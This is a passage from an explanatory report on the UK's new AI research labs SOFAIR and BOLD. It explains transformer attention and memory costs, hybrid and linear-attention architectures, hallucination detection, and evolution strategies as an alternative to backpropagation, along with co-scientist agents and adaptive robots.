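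The researchers' backgrounds suggest some likely directions. Barber wrote a textbook on probabilistic machine learning, an approach that treats a model's answers as matters of degree. Of the Oxford leads, Yarin Gal studies uncertainty in AI, Mark van der Wilk works on probabilistic models, Michael Bronstein designs neural networks that use geometry and symmetry, and Michael Wooldridge studies how AI agents interact. Mirella Lapata, who works on language processing at the University of Edinburgh, wants the lab to ask "deeper questions about the architectures, data, and learning principles" behind AI.

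Some of the new designs will draw on how the human brain combines different kinds of thinking, although the universities have not named a mechanism. In *Introducing Sakana AI's Frontier Intelligence Group*, the Japanese company Sakana AI (2026) points out that biological intelligence learns continuously and needs far less data to cope with new situations. This is a good reason to think that better methods exist, but a weaker reason to think they will run well on a home computer, because a brain and a graphics processor are good at very different operations.

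### How a transformer handles text

The dominant architecture is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Most of the weights in a layer process each token separately. The part that moves information between tokens is called attention, and it has four steps:

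1. From each token's numbers, the layer calculates three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what the token needs, the key represents what it can offer, and the value is the information it passes on.
2. The layer compares the token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so a good match gets a high score.
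3. It converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values in proportion to those shares.

In "Ada lent me her bike", for example, a high share for "Ada" would carry information about Ada to the token "her". If qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ are the query, key and value of token i, and d is the length of a query, token i gives token j the share

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

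and receives the total Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer does all this several dozen times in parallel with different weights, and each copy is called a head.

A text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons per head. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A hundred times as much text takes about 10,000 times as many comparisons, which is why people call attention quadratic.

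Attention adds little computation for short texts. A typical model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers needs about 16 billion operations per token for the weights alone. Attention doesn't need as many until there are about 30,000 earlier tokens. By 100,000 tokens, it needs more than three times as many operations as the weights. More efficient attention would help someone using a model to read a long contract, but it would do little for someone asking quick questions.

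Generating text also takes memory. A model writes one token at a time, and generating each new one requires the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. Recalculating them every time would be extremely slow, so the computer stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), memory is usually the limiting factor when a model generates text.

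### What fits on a home computer?

Developers usually publish a model's weights as 16-bit numbers, which take up 2 bytes each. A model with 8 billion weights therefore needs 16 GB, which is all the memory on a 16 GB laptop. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to about 4 GB, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

The cache needs memory in addition to the weights. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory needed per layer for several designs. In one common design, groups of heads share their keys and values, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token, or 4,096 bytes. With 32 layers, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes 13.1 GB, more than three times as much as the compressed weights. If the heads did not share keys and values, it would take 52 GB.

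The table compares this model with three others of the same size. Two of them use Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer whose memory stays the same size however long the text is. The speeds are calculated by assuming that the laptop can read 100 GB of memory a second and must read all the weights and stored text once per token, so they are upper limits.

| Design of the 32 layers | Memory for 100,000 tokens | Total with 4-bit weights | Tokens per second |
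|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in all 32 | 13.1 GB | 17.1 GB | 6 |
| Full attention in 8; the other 24 cover only the latest 4,096 tokens | 3.7 GB | 7.7 GB | 13 |
| Full attention in 8; Gated DeltaNet in the other 24 | 3.3 GB | 7.3 GB | 14 |
| Gated DeltaNet in all 32 | 0.04 GB | 4.0 GB | 25 |

The first design does not fit on the laptop, but the other three do. The second is still a transformer, which weakens the memory argument for a new architecture. Limiting most layers to recent text saves almost as much memory as replacing them with Gated DeltaNet, and developers can also compress the cache. A mixed design like the third therefore has to be justified mainly by better answers or cheaper training.

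With a short text, all four designs would run at close to 25 tokens per second, because reading the weights takes most of the time. To speed up an ordinary chat, a lab would have to use fewer weights, store them in fewer bits, or produce more than one token each time the computer reads them.

### Replacing the cache with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, gets rid of the growing cache by changing how a layer scores a match. The exponential in the standard formula needs the query and key together. Linear attention instead puts each through a function φ separately and multiplies the results. As *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains, the order of the calculation can then change:

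Σⱼ (φ(qᵢ)ᵀφ(kⱼ)) vⱼᵀ = φ(qᵢ)ᵀ (Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)vⱼᵀ)

The sum in the right-hand brackets does not involve the query, so the layer can keep it as a running total, add one term for each new token, and discard the individual keys and values. It also keeps a second, smaller total so that the shares still add up to 1. The work per token no longer grows with the length of the text.

The drawback is that a running total of fixed size has limited capacity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts it at about 128 associations per head for a typical 128-by-128 table of numbers. Lists of 128 numbers can point in at most 128 directions that are all at right angles to one another, so further entries start to blur old ones.

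State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also carry forward a fixed-size state and update it at each token. Much of the recent progress has come from managing this state better. Before Gated DeltaNet stores a new value under a key, it removes some of what it already holds under that key, and it also lets everything fade slightly. In the version that Merrill and colleagues used, the state S changes at each token t as follows:

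Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − 2βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, control the fading and the removal, respectively. When β is ½, the layer erases the old value completely. When β is above ½, the layer reverses the value's sign, which helps it track things that flip back and forth, such as whether a light is on after a series of switch presses. Kimi Delta Attention, a variant described in *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), lets different parts of the memory fade at different rates.

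According to the theory summarised in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026), attention is good at copying and recalling earlier text, while recurrent layers, which carry a state forward from token to token, are better at following a sequence of changes. Not every recurrent model has this advantage. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that state-space models with linear updates can express no more than an ordinary transformer. Merrill and colleagues agree about Mamba but show that the sign reversal lets Gated DeltaNet do more.

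Transformers can also work around this limitation by writing out intermediate steps before answering, which makes the theoretical argument for replacing them less urgent. However, every extra step takes time and memory, and home computers have limited speed and memory.

Recall is the more serious problem for models with no attention. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) considers a task in which the model must repeat an earlier word, and a number in the text specifies how far back that word is. The paper proves that a pure state-space model needs a state that grows in proportion to the number of possible positions. But this minimum is quite low. For 100,000 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it is about 200 kilobytes, while a single Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid holds more than a megabyte.

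In practice, these models fail long before that limit. Merrill and colleagues report scores for Falcon Mamba, a pure state-space model with 7 billion weights, on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts. The model scored 68% on texts of about 4,000 tokens, 24% at 16,000 and zero at 64,000. Its developers trained it on different data from that used for the other models in the comparison, which may explain part of the drop.

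### What hybrids have achieved

Hybrid models keep full attention in some layers, often a quarter, and use a fixed-size memory in the rest. They are already widely used. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, for example, has full attention in 16 of its 64 layers. SOFAIR therefore needs to beat a good hybrid as well as a plain transformer.

Most of the *Olmo Hybrid* team work at the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit. One was also at Cambridge, a SOFAIR partner, but the team published its results before the government announced the lab. The team started with the design of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-weight transformer in which three-quarters of the layers cover only recent text. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet and trained the new model on 6 trillion tokens. Because they kept almost everything else the same, this is a much fairer test than comparing models from different companies.

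The hybrid needed 35% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to predict web text as accurately. It needed 49% fewer to match Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The two models need about the same compute per token, so the savings in compute were similar.

The hybrid also did better on long texts. At about 64,000 tokens, it scored 85.0% on RULER, compared with 70.9% for Olmo 3. But the team had also changed how the hybrid handles word positions. When both models used the same method, the hybrid scored 76.9%, so the new layers alone account for less than half of the 14-point gain. Olmo 3 was slightly ahead on the shortest texts in the test.

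The advantage seems to shrink as models get larger. In the team's smaller experiments, the hybrid's average error was 6.8% lower than the transformer's at 60 million weights and 1.9% lower at 1 billion, though these gaps are approximate because the models at each size did not match exactly. The hybrid still had an advantage at 7 billion weights, but this doesn't establish that it would have one at a hundred times that size.

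After further training to follow instructions, the hybrid stayed ahead of Olmo 3 on general knowledge but solved 10% of the problems in a 2024 US school mathematics competition, against Olmo 3's 24%. The team had reused training data prepared for Olmo 3 and thinks new data could help.

The team also had trouble with software. To get reliable answers, it had to switch off a standard optimisation, and the hybrid then produced text at roughly 50% to 90% of Olmo 3's speed. The answers were probably unreliable because small rounding errors build up as a layer updates its state thousands of times. Storing the state more precisely seemed to fix this, and the state is small enough for a home computer to do so. SOFAIR's engineers will probably still spend a lot of time on problems like these.

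*Olmo Hybrid* also shows roughly how much compute a convincing experiment takes. By the team's estimate, each of the two models took about 2.6 × 10²³ operations to train. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is about 180,000 GPU hours each, or 360,000 for the pair. If SOFAIR has the same 3 million GPU hours as BOLD for its first 18 months, eight such comparisons would use nearly all of them.

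Researchers can test a new kind of attention with much less compute by putting it into a model that someone else has already trained. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* cites LolCats, a project that converted a transformer to linear attention in 454 GPU hours. SOFAIR's decision not to build on existing models seems to rule this out for its main work. The decision makes sense if the lab's ideas differ too much from a transformer to reuse its weights, but it would be a waste not to use conversion for early tests.

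### Producing several tokens at once

Diffusion language models address a problem that linear attention does not, which is that a model has to read all its weights for every token. In the most common type, developers hide random tokens in a text and train the network to fill them in. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks, fills in some of them, and repeats until none are left. *DiffIE* (2026) credits three systems from 2024 and 2025, MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, with making this a viable alternative to writing one token at a time.

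A home laptop that reads a model's weights 25 times a second could produce 100 tokens a second instead of 25 if the model filled in four blanks on each pass rather than one. The extra arithmetic would often add little time, because the processor spends much of an ordinary chat waiting for data from memory.

The model fills in each blank in a pass independently, so the words can clash. If it is choosing between "New Delhi" and "Mexico City" for two blanks, it may write "New City". Filling in fewer blanks per pass reduces these errors but is slower. The basic method also lets every token draw on later ones, so a change anywhere can make the stored keys and values out of date, and the computer has to recalculate them.

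*Retrofitting Linear Attention into Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses the memory problem with LLaDA-Hybrid, which uses full attention within each block of text and a fixed-size memory for the blocks before it. Combinations like this suit a university lab because there are many versions to try.

These architecture projects show which ideas researchers outside SOFAIR are already pursuing. SOFAIR may choose something quite different.

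### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

SOFAIR has a stronger record on uncertainty, because Gal's group at Oxford developed one of the best-known methods for detecting made-up answers. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so it splits the probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". The model can therefore look unsure even when its likely responses all mean the same thing.

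Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, including Gal, addressed this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They ask a model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second model checks which answers imply each other, and the method groups those together. The simplest version measures how spread out the answers are across the groups with the formula H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. A high H suggests that the model is guessing. H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, about 1.03 if they split five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ in meaning.

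The researchers tested this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a random wrong answer and a random right answer, semantic entropy scored the wrong one higher 79% of the time, compared with 69% for measuring the spread of wordings and 50% for chance. This is a useful improvement, but a doctor or a lawyer couldn't rely on a method that is wrong about one time in five.

Semantic entropy also misses errors that a model repeats consistently, as its developers acknowledged, because it only detects answers that vary. If a model has learned something false, it will give the same wrong answer all ten times and score 0.

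Later work has reduced the computation such checks need and, in some settings, made them more accurate. Kossen and colleagues, again with Gal, showed in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) that a small classifier could estimate the score from a model's internal numbers during a single answer, so the model doesn't have to write ten. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained classifiers to spot invented names, dates and similar details in long answers. On one large open-weight model, their classifier scored 0.90 on the same kind of measure, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Their method requires someone to first label many examples as true or false. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) instead presents the same evidence to an unchanged model in several ways and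 calculates probabilities for meanings from the probabilities of its responses.

All of these methods add a check to a finished model. SOFAIR could instead try to build an uncertainty estimate into the model's architecture. It is less clear whether architecture is the main problem.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In late October, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

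These rates are not comparable with the semantic entropy results, and a model can lower its rate by declining more questions without answering any more correctly. Still, the range is very wide. The companies don't publish their full architectures, but if the models are as similar as Barber suggests, most of the difference must come from how the companies train them and what they reward. A lab that wants fewer confident mistakes might get further by changing the training and rewards than by replacing the transformer.

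### Would running on ordinary hardware be new?

Neither UKRI nor the UK government has defined the "widely available hardware" that SOFAIR is aiming for, so the term might include a university server with one graphics processor as well as a home computer.

If the aim is just to run a capable model on a laptop, developers have already done it. Olmo 3 needs about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Merrill and colleagues found that a version trained to reason step by step solved 58% of the problems in the 2025 edition of the same mathematics competition and 88% of the tasks in a standard test of writing short programs. They ran those tests on data-centre chips without 4-bit rounding, so a laptop version might do slightly worse. Qwen3.5-27B needs about 13.5 GB at 4 bits and would fit on a laptop with 24 GB. Most people's computers don't have enough memory for larger open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs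 about 60 GB, and Ornith-397B about 200 GB.

A new architecture would have to outperform these models at the same size. Speed is one target, since models that reason step by step may write thousands of tokens before they answer. On the laptop in the earlier example, 10,000 tokens would take about six minutes with Olmo 3 and more than 20 with Qwen3.5-27B. Few people would wait that long when an online service could answer in seconds. Knowledge is another target. A small model can store fewer facts, but a design that reliably looked them up in stored documents could make up for that.

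Matching the small models that companies give away will also take much of SOFAIR's computing time. Merrill and colleagues estimate that Alibaba used about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train Qwen 3 8B, a model that fits easily on a laptop. On the same assumptions as before, that is 1.2 million GPU hours, or 60% of the 2 million that a lab can expect in a year. A saving of 35%, as in *Olmo Hybrid*, would reduce this to about 780,000 hours. To release a competitive model and still have enough GPU time for research, SOFAIR would need a considerably larger saving or a much smaller model.

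People who run a model at home also depend on whoever trained it. A single data-centre chip would need about 20 years to train Olmo Hybrid, and a typical home computer would need much longer. SOFAIR's work on distributed systems could help if it let many less powerful computers share a training run, but neither UKRI nor the universities have promised that people will be able to train the lab's models on ordinary hardware.

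## What does the Oxford-led lab, BOLD, plan to change about how AI learns?

BOLD has three lines of research: training AI without backpropagation, building AI that does research with people, and helping robots adapt from very little data. The University of Oxford describes each in a sentence and names no methods. According to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*, Jim Naismith, who heads the university's Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division, expects BOLD to look for breakthroughs "outside the current LLM approach". (An LLM is a large language model.)

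The best guide to what the lab will try is its members' published research. Most of that work began before the award, so it is little evidence of what the public money has achieved. "Open-ended learning", the phrase in the lab's name, means learning that keeps producing new ideas or behaviours without a fixed end point. BOLD's members often tackle very different problems by generating many variants, testing them, and building on the ones that work.

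### Backpropagation and its memory cost

A chain of two units can show how backpropagation calculates the effect of a small change in each weight. Suppose the input is 2, the weights are 3 and 0.5, and each unit only multiplies its input by its weight. The first unit outputs 2 × 3 = 6, and the second outputs 6 × 0.5 = 3. If the correct answer is 5 and the error is the squared difference, the error is (5 − 3)² = 4.

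The program then works backwards:

1. It finds the slope of the error at the output, which is 2 × (3 − 5) = −4. The negative sign means that a higher output would reduce the error.
2. The second weight multiplies 6, so its slope is −4 × 6 = −24.
3. To get back to the first unit, the program multiplies the output's slope by the second weight: −4 × 0.5 = −2.
4. The first weight multiplies the input, 2, so its slope is −2 × 2 = −4.

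Both weights should rise, and the second should rise more. If the program changes each weight by a hundredth of its slope, the weights become 3.04 and 0.74, the output becomes 4.50, and the error falls from 4 to 0.25.

Step 2 used the 6 that the first unit produced in the forward pass. A real network has to keep numbers like this for every layer and every token until the backward pass reaches them. For a batch of 100,000 tokens, the inputs to a single matrix of width 4,096 take up 0.8 GB at 16 bits, and a model with 8 billion weights has more than a hundred such sets of inputs. Developers can discard most of them and recalculate them later, but that increases the arithmetic by about a third.

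Training also requires storing several extra numbers for each weight, including its slope, a more precise copy of the weight, and two running averages that Adam, the most popular training method, uses to decide how much to change the weight. A common set-up uses 16 bytes per weight, so training a model with 8 billion weights takes 128 GB of memory. Running the same model takes 16 GB.

Another limitation of backpropagation is that it needs slopes. If a model's weights can only be whole numbers, or if the model passes a question to a calculator halfway through, a tiny change in a weight may have no effect. The slope is then zero or undefined, so the program can't use it to adjust the weights.

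### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, do without the backward pass:

1. Make many copies of the model and add different small random numbers, or noise, to each copy's weights.
2. Run each copy on the task and give it a score.
3. Move the original weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly.

*Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update as

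θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σ rₙεₙ

where θ is the list of weights, α sets the size of the step, N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise for copy n, and rₙ is that copy's score after adjustment so that the scores average zero.

The two-unit network shows why this works and why it takes extra trials. Adding 0.1 to both weights cuts the error to 1.64, and subtracting 0.1 from both raises it to 7.18. These trials show that raising the weights together helps, but not which weight is responsible. The program then raises the first weight and lowers the second, which gives an error of 6.35, and does the reverse, which gives 2.31. Combining the two pairs of trials gives estimated slopes of −3.8 and −24.0, close to the exact values of −4 and −24.

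Estimating the slopes for two weights took two pairs of trials. A model with 8 billion weights would need billions of trials to estimate every slope well this way, whereas backpropagation gets them all from one forward pass and one backward pass. This is the main reason almost everyone uses backpropagation. Evolution strategies can work with far fewer trials because random errors partly cancel out over many small updates, but the estimates are always noisy.

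The advantage is that each trial is simple. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, compared with six in ordinary training, and the program doesn't have to store each layer's results. The method needs only a score at the end, so the model can use whole numbers, calculators or anything else that runs.

### How low-rank noise makes the trials cheaper

Ordinary evolution strategies are very slow on large models because each copy of the model needs its own noise for every weight. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) sped them up with a method called EGGROLL, described in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. The paper's senior authors are Foerster and Shimon Whiteson. The University of Oxford announced Whiteson's role in BOLD in *Professor Anisoara Calinescu and Professor Shimon Whiteson join new UK AI research*.

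EGGROLL builds the noise for each matrix from two short lists of random numbers, a and b. The noise in row i and column j is aᵢ × bⱼ. Mathematicians call a matrix like this "rank one". For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the saving is a factor of 2,048:

| | Ordinary noise | Rank-one noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers per copy | 16,777,216 | 8,192 |
| Memory per copy at 16 bits | 33.6 MB | 16 KB |
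| Memory for 1,000 copies | 33.6 GB | 16 MB |

The program never has to build the full noise matrix. If W is the original matrix, x is the input and σ sets the strength of the noise, then

(W + σabᵀ)x = Wx + σa(b·x)

The first term on the right uses the same matrix W for every copy, so the chip can process many copies together. The second term needs only the two short lists. This second term adds about 0.06% to the arithmetic for a matrix of this size, according to Sarkar and colleagues' formula.

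This matters for speed because an H100 chip can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. With ordinary noise, the chip has to read a whole matrix for each copy and uses each number only once, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. With rank-one noise, 352 copies are enough to keep the chip busy on a matrix 8,192 numbers wide. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it. It was also about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies with many copies, though that figure is not a comparison with backpropagation.

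The simple noise does not restrict what the model can learn. Averaging over thousands of copies removes the very regular pattern in each copy's noise, so the update can change the matrix in any direction.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), two researchers at Purdue University in the US, have since examined the method independently in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*. They calculated that, for a 4,096-wide matrix, rank-one noise makes the sampling error only 0.098% larger than ordinary noise does. They also constructed an artificial problem in which the rank-one method moves away from the best answer, but they found little sign of this in real language models. Using more complex noise gave no consistent benefit and took 12% to 25% longer. The strength of the noise mattered far more, and quadrupling it reduced the average score by 70% to 100%.

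The remaining problem is that the sampling error was large to begin with. In Kaya and Hashemi's simplified model, if N random directions are tried for a matrix with m rows and n columns, the expected squared error is about (mn + 1)/N times the squared size of the true slopes. With a million directions, this ratio is about 17 for the 4,096-wide matrix, so the error is about four times as large as the true slopes.

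The researchers averaged 8,192 directions for small blocks of 256 weights from a real model and got almost the same answer as backpropagation. By their formula, doing as well on the 4,096-wide matrix would take more than 400 million directions. With EGGROLL, each trial takes much less computation, but the number of trials the program needs hardly changes.

### What the method has achieved

The best results come from improving an already trained model. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a standard method that generates several answers to each question and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. They gave both methods the same hardware and time to train a model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO reached 23%. Because EGGROLL needs less memory, it could generate 1,024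 answers at once on one chip, compared with 64 for GRPO.

They also trained a 14-billion-weight model, which would have been too large to train with GRPO on their hardware, for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its score on a US school mathematics competition rose from 13% to 30% for the 2024 edition and from 7% to 33% for 2025. On a harder competition, it rose by only two points, to 13%. The run took 384 GPU hours, so BOLD's initial allocation of 3 million hours would be enough for about 7,800 such runs.

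These models were recurrent, which suits EGGROLL because recurrent models don't need a growing cache for each answer. On a transformer with 4 billion weights, EGGROLL only tied with reinforcement learning. Both raised the average score on five mathematics tests from 28.0% to 41.4%. Still, a tie is a good result for a method that many researchers had considered hopeless for models of this size.

Kaya and Hashemi improved on EGGROLL with a 37-line change to its published code. EGGROLL tests each piece of noise twice, once added and once subtracted. Their version tests it once and compares the score with the other copies' average score, so it can make more updates in the same time. In about 29 hours, it raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on 500 mathematics problems to 52.8%, compared with 44.7% for EGGROLL. Of 14 comparisons, 11 showed a significant improvement and none showed a significant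 loss. The study confirms that EGGROLL works, but it doesn't show that EGGROLL is better than backpropagation, because Kaya and Hashemi did not compare either version with it.

Kaya and Hashemi's experiments show that the approach needs little hardware. Most of their runs used one 80 GB chip, and the largest used two. Training every weight in a 14-billion-weight model with backpropagation, at the common 16 bytes per weight, would take 224 GB, plus memory for the layers' outputs. However, developers already commonly save memory by using backpropagation to train only a small set of added weights.

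Evolution strategies may also be useful where variety matters. Sarkar and colleagues used them to train a model to get at least one of four answers right, which is difficult to do with backpropagation. The model's answers became more varied, whereas training it to get a single answer right made it settle on one. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that models trained with evolution strategies can solve a broader range of problems than those trained with GRPO. This could help AI systems meant to suggest research ideas.

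Training a model from scratch is much harder. Sarkar and colleagues tried it with a recurrent language model of about 4.9 million weights that used only whole-number arithmetic. It scored 3.40 bits per byte on unseen text, where lower is better. A transformer of the same width and depth, trained with backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, scored 3.58. But the evolved model needed around 180 times as many GPU hours, and the transformer was a weak baseline because the team trained it with a basic optimiser instead of Adam. Both models performed poorly by current standards, as large language models score below 1.

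The 180-fold increase runs counter to BOLD's aim of making training cheaper. The experiment is more encouraging about running costs, because chips can do whole-number arithmetic quickly and with little energy. A model like this could therefore be cheap to use even if it is expensive to train.

Other researchers see problems with using evolution strategies on large language models. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that applying them directly to all of a model's weights is "ineffective and unstable". *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) accepts that the approach works but notes that it often takes many GPU hours, so anyone with only a few chips faces long waits. Both papers propose more efficient ways to search. Mark van der Wilk, one of SOFAIR's Oxford leads, co-wrote a 2026 paper on how well evolution strategies scale.

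BOLD could claim a clear success if it trained a model with at least a billion weights from scratch, without backpropagation, and matched a conventional model trained for the same number of GPU hours. A more modest success would be a useful model that backpropagation cannot train, such as one with a calculator or a database built into it. Judging by the published results, the modest success looks much more likely. BOLD may also be considering other replacements for backpropagation.

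### Could scattered computers train one model?

When several computers train a model with backpropagation, they normally have to exchange the slopes they calculate after every step. For a model with 8 billion weights, the slopes take up 16 GB at 16 bits each. Data centres have special cables for this. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take almost two hours to send the slopes from one step.

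Evolution strategies need far less communication. Computers generate random numbers from a starting value, or seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If every computer has the others' seeds, each one only has to share its scores. The others can then recreate its noise from its seed and make the same update.

Sarkar and colleagues made the messages even smaller by recording only whether adding each piece of noise was better than subtracting it, worse, or no different. Five of these results fit in one byte. The results for 1,048,576 copies, tested in pairs, take up about 105 KB regardless of the model's size, and the same home connection could send them in a fraction of a second.

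They built this system to reduce network traffic in their own experiments, and training over the public internet would be harder. Every computer has to hold the whole model, which rules out large models on ordinary machines. Each one also has to process everyone else's noise to make the update. Rounding differences between types of chip could make the copies of the model drift apart, though a model that uses only whole numbers would avoid this. A careless or malicious participant could send false scores, so someone would have to check a sample of them.

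Backpropagation is also less tied to data centres than it was. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed DiLoCo, a method in which each computer trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging its changes with the rest. The messages are still large but infrequent. Evolution strategies therefore have to beat this kind of training on total cost, including the extra computing they need. Spreading the work over more computers lets more people contribute, but it does not reduce the amount of work.

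A group of universities pooling their servers would be a realistic first test of BOLD's work on decentralised development. If they could train a useful model over ordinary internet connections, they would depend less on access to one very large machine.

### AI that does research with people

A "co-scientist" is an AI system that takes part in research alongside people. Typically, a researcher gives it a question, and it reads earlier work, proposes explanations, and suggests or runs experiments to test them. It then revises the explanations based on the results, while the researcher decides which ones are worth pursuing. BOLD wants to train such systems to work with people, but it has published little about how they would collaborate.

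Its members have done more on automating research into machine learning itself, where a computer can run the experiments. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DiscoGen, a program that generates research problems for AI agents. Foerster and Whiteson were among the supervisors. An agent might have to write a new error formula and a new network design, then test them on a simulated walking robot and a video game. DiscoGen then measures how well the submitted code works on a robot task and a game that the agent has never seen.

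If the final test were not hidden, an agent could tune its code to one set of data without discovering anything general. DiscoGen also lets researchers make a problem easier or harder by choosing which parts of the code the agent must write.

It can generate about 99 billion different problems. For each area of research, the number is

6b(2ᵐ − 1)(3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

where b is the number of alternative versions of the code, m is the number of parts an agent might have to write, and d is the number of datasets. Each dataset can be for practice, for the final test, or unused, which is where the 3ᵈ comes from. The rest of the last bracket removes the cases with no practice data or no test data. Image classification has one version, four parts and nine datasets, which gives 1,679,400 problems.

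The total overstates the variety, because 98% of the problems come from one area, in which several agents learn together, and many differ only in which datasets they use. Even so, the earlier collections that Goldie and colleagues examined had 7 to 75 problems each, too few to train an agent without it memorising them.

Three open-weight models were tested on a fixed selection of problems. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced working code in 66% of attempts, and the other two managed 52%. When the models had to write every part of an algorithm at once, the best success rate fell to 41%. None of them beat the standard human-written algorithms overall. On the hidden tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 998 on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, and the human-written code scored 1,144, which means the model would win about 30% of comparisons. The models were free to write the standard algorithms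 themselves, so even matching them would have been a modest result.

Practising on more problems improved an agent's scores. Goldie and colleagues had another AI model revise the agent's instructions 30 times, using either the same problem throughout or a different one each time. On new problems from the same areas of research, the agent scored 965 after practising on one problem and 1,067 after practising on different ones. In areas its instructions had not been tuned for, the gain was smaller, from 983 to 1,024, and could be partly chance.

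*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets agents rewrite themselves. Foerster contributed as a member of Meta's FAIR research group, so this is not a BOLD project, though it fits the lab's interests closely. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does a task and another that edits the whole program, including the editing part. The system keeps an archive of past versions. It picks one, usually one that has performed well, and has it write a modified copy, which is then tested and added to the archive. The language model stays the same, so all the improvement comes from the surrounding code and instructions.

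| Task | First version | Best version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether conferences accepted research papers | 0 | 0.710 | 0.630, an existing AI reviewer |
| Designing goals for training a simulated robot | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, a standard goal |
| Editing software | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, an earlier self-improving system |

The first row overstates the gain. The first version scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the right one. The hyperagents also did no better on software than a system people had designed for that purpose, but they had the advantage of being able to move between subjects without anyone redesigning them. Editing skills they developed on papers and robots also helped them produce better agents for grading mathematics.

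Zhang and colleagues used fixed sets of tasks and did not find that improvement speeds up or continues without limit. The archive keeps mediocre versions, which are sometimes better starting points than the current best one. Removing it almost stopped progress, which is some evidence for the open-ended approach in BOLD's name.

Companies' AI systems have gone much further. In 2026, they proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and found faster algorithms for basic problems in computer science, and AI now does a growing share of the leading labs' own research. The DiscoGen results are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest AI can do, especially as all three models tested date from 2025. BOLD is unlikely to catch up with these companies by building a more powerful general research agent.

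BOLD may have more to offer in measuring and directing such agents. A computer can check a mathematical proof step by step, but judging whether a new training method is better takes experiments on data that nobody tuned it for. DiscoGen, which anyone can use, provides those experiments. Naismith described BOLD's focus as putting "the human in the loop". Companies may be doing less of this too, since they have strong reasons to build agents that need as little human help as possible.

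To show that its approach works, BOLD could give some research teams its co-scientist and others a leading company's agent, then compare what they discover and how well they understand it. If teams do just as well by handing the whole problem to the company's agent, there will be little demand for BOLD's version. BOLD's co-scientist would also do little for the independence the government wants if it relied on an American company's model. Goldie and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to improve their agent's instructions, and Zhang and colleagues built hyperagents around closed models.

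### Robots that keep a store of behaviours

Robots can't learn by making billions of attempts, because each one takes time, wears out parts and may end in a fall. A robot's onboard computer is also far less powerful than a data centre. Antoine Cully, who leads Imperial's part of BOLD, has worked on this problem for more than a decade. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully and three colleagues gave a six-legged robot thousands of ways to walk in advance, so that it could switch to another when a leg broke.

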